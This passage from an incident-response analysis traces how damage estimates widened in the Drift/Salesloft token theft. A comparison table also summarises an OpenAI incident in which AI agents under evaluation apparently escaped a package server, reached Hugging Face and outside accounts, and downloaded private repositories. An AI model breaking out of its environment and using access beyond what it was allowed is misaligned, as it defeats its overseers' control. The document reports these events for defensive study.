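Drift is an agent that chats with visitors to a company's website and passes information from them to other systems, such as the company's Salesforce customer database. For each connection, it holds a token, a credential that lets it act in the other system without a password. In August 2025, thieves who had obtained these tokens used them to export data from Drift's customers. They didn't need to change what Drift wrote to visitors, so a search of its conversations for bad content would have found nothing.

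Google's Threat Intelligence Group published the first detailed account on 26 August, describing the thefts as attacks on Salesforce databases that ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft said at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. It had worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens for that connection on 20 August.

Two days after its first account, Google widened the scope to every system connected to Drift. It had found that on 9 August the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

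The email theft happened on the second day of the window that Google had already announced. The dates were right, but the investigators had looked at only one channel. This mattered because revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August did nothing about the tokens for other connections.

The general argument against estimating damage from reach is much weaker for stolen credentials such as access tokens. If a thief has taken some tokens from a store, it is safest to assume the thief could have taken any of them, and replacing a token takes far less work than proving that nobody copied it. The companies began with the connection where they had seen the theft. Salesloft could instead have begun with a list of every token Drift held and narrowed it as evidence came in.

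The estimated start of the incident also changed. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and reported Mandiant's findings in early September. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there.

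This put the start of the intrusion in March, about five months before the first known theft of customers' data. It did not show that the thieves had been taking customers' data the whole time, so Salesloft needed separate time windows for the break-in and the misuse of the tokens.

Google analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Each had to search its own logs to find out what, if anything, the thieves had exported. Google reported that the thieves deleted records of their database queries but that the underlying logs survived. It also found that they searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, so a customer could have to trace the theft through those services too. If an employee had pasted a cloud password into a support ticket, the thieves might have it, even though Drift had never held that password.

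### How the estimates changed

| Incident and question | First estimate | Later estimate | Evidence that changed it | Step that could have caught it sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: what was compromised? | One package server (5 July) | The server, a route to the internet, Hugging Face and several outside accounts | The alert of 19 July and files in the storage account | Keeping the evaluations off until staff knew what the agents had done with the server |
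| Hugging Face: who was responsible? | An unknown AI model (16 July) | OpenAI's agents (20 July) | Matching credentials, server address and account name | Exchanging hashed identifiers on 17 July |
| Hugging Face: customers' data | Still under assessment | Five datasets, with contents later described less firmly | Launchpad logs matched with platform logs | A record of which datasets each credential had opened |
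| Hugging Face: source code | Published software clean | Still clean, but agents had write access and downloaded four private repositories | The timeline's reconstruction and OpenAI's records | Searching repository history for every stolen key |
| Drift: which connections? | Salesforce only (26 August) | All connections (28 August) | Mail read through the email connection on 9 August | Treating every token in the same store as stolen |
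| Drift: when did it begin? | 8 August | Break-in from March, known thefts from August | Mandiant's investigation of Salesloft's GitHub account | Tracing back at once from the tokens to the systems that held them |

The steps in the last column were chosen with hindsight. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's staff could not know that the agents would find another way out, and keeping every evaluation off after each server fault would be disruptive. The easiest steps are exchanging identifiers and replacing all tokens from one store, and a company could adopt both without waiting for better evidence that they work.

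Two incidents cannot show how often first estimates are too narrow. Both were large enough to attract outside investigators and to make the companies publish corrections. A comparison like this one omits companies that got their first estimate right and companies that got it wrong but never looked again, because neither publishes a correction.

The accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion are also not fully independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. If the two companies give the same figure, one may simply have taken it from the other.

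Both incidents were mainly about access. The intruders took data and keys, and the investigators traced which systems they had entered. Nobody had to work out whether a false statement had passed through a summary, a second agent and a spreadsheet into a payment, which is the purchasing company's hardest problem. The two cases support keeping logs outside an agent's control, listing its credentials and searching further back in time for the source than for the damage. Neither case tested claim matching, taint rules or hop-by-hop checks on text.
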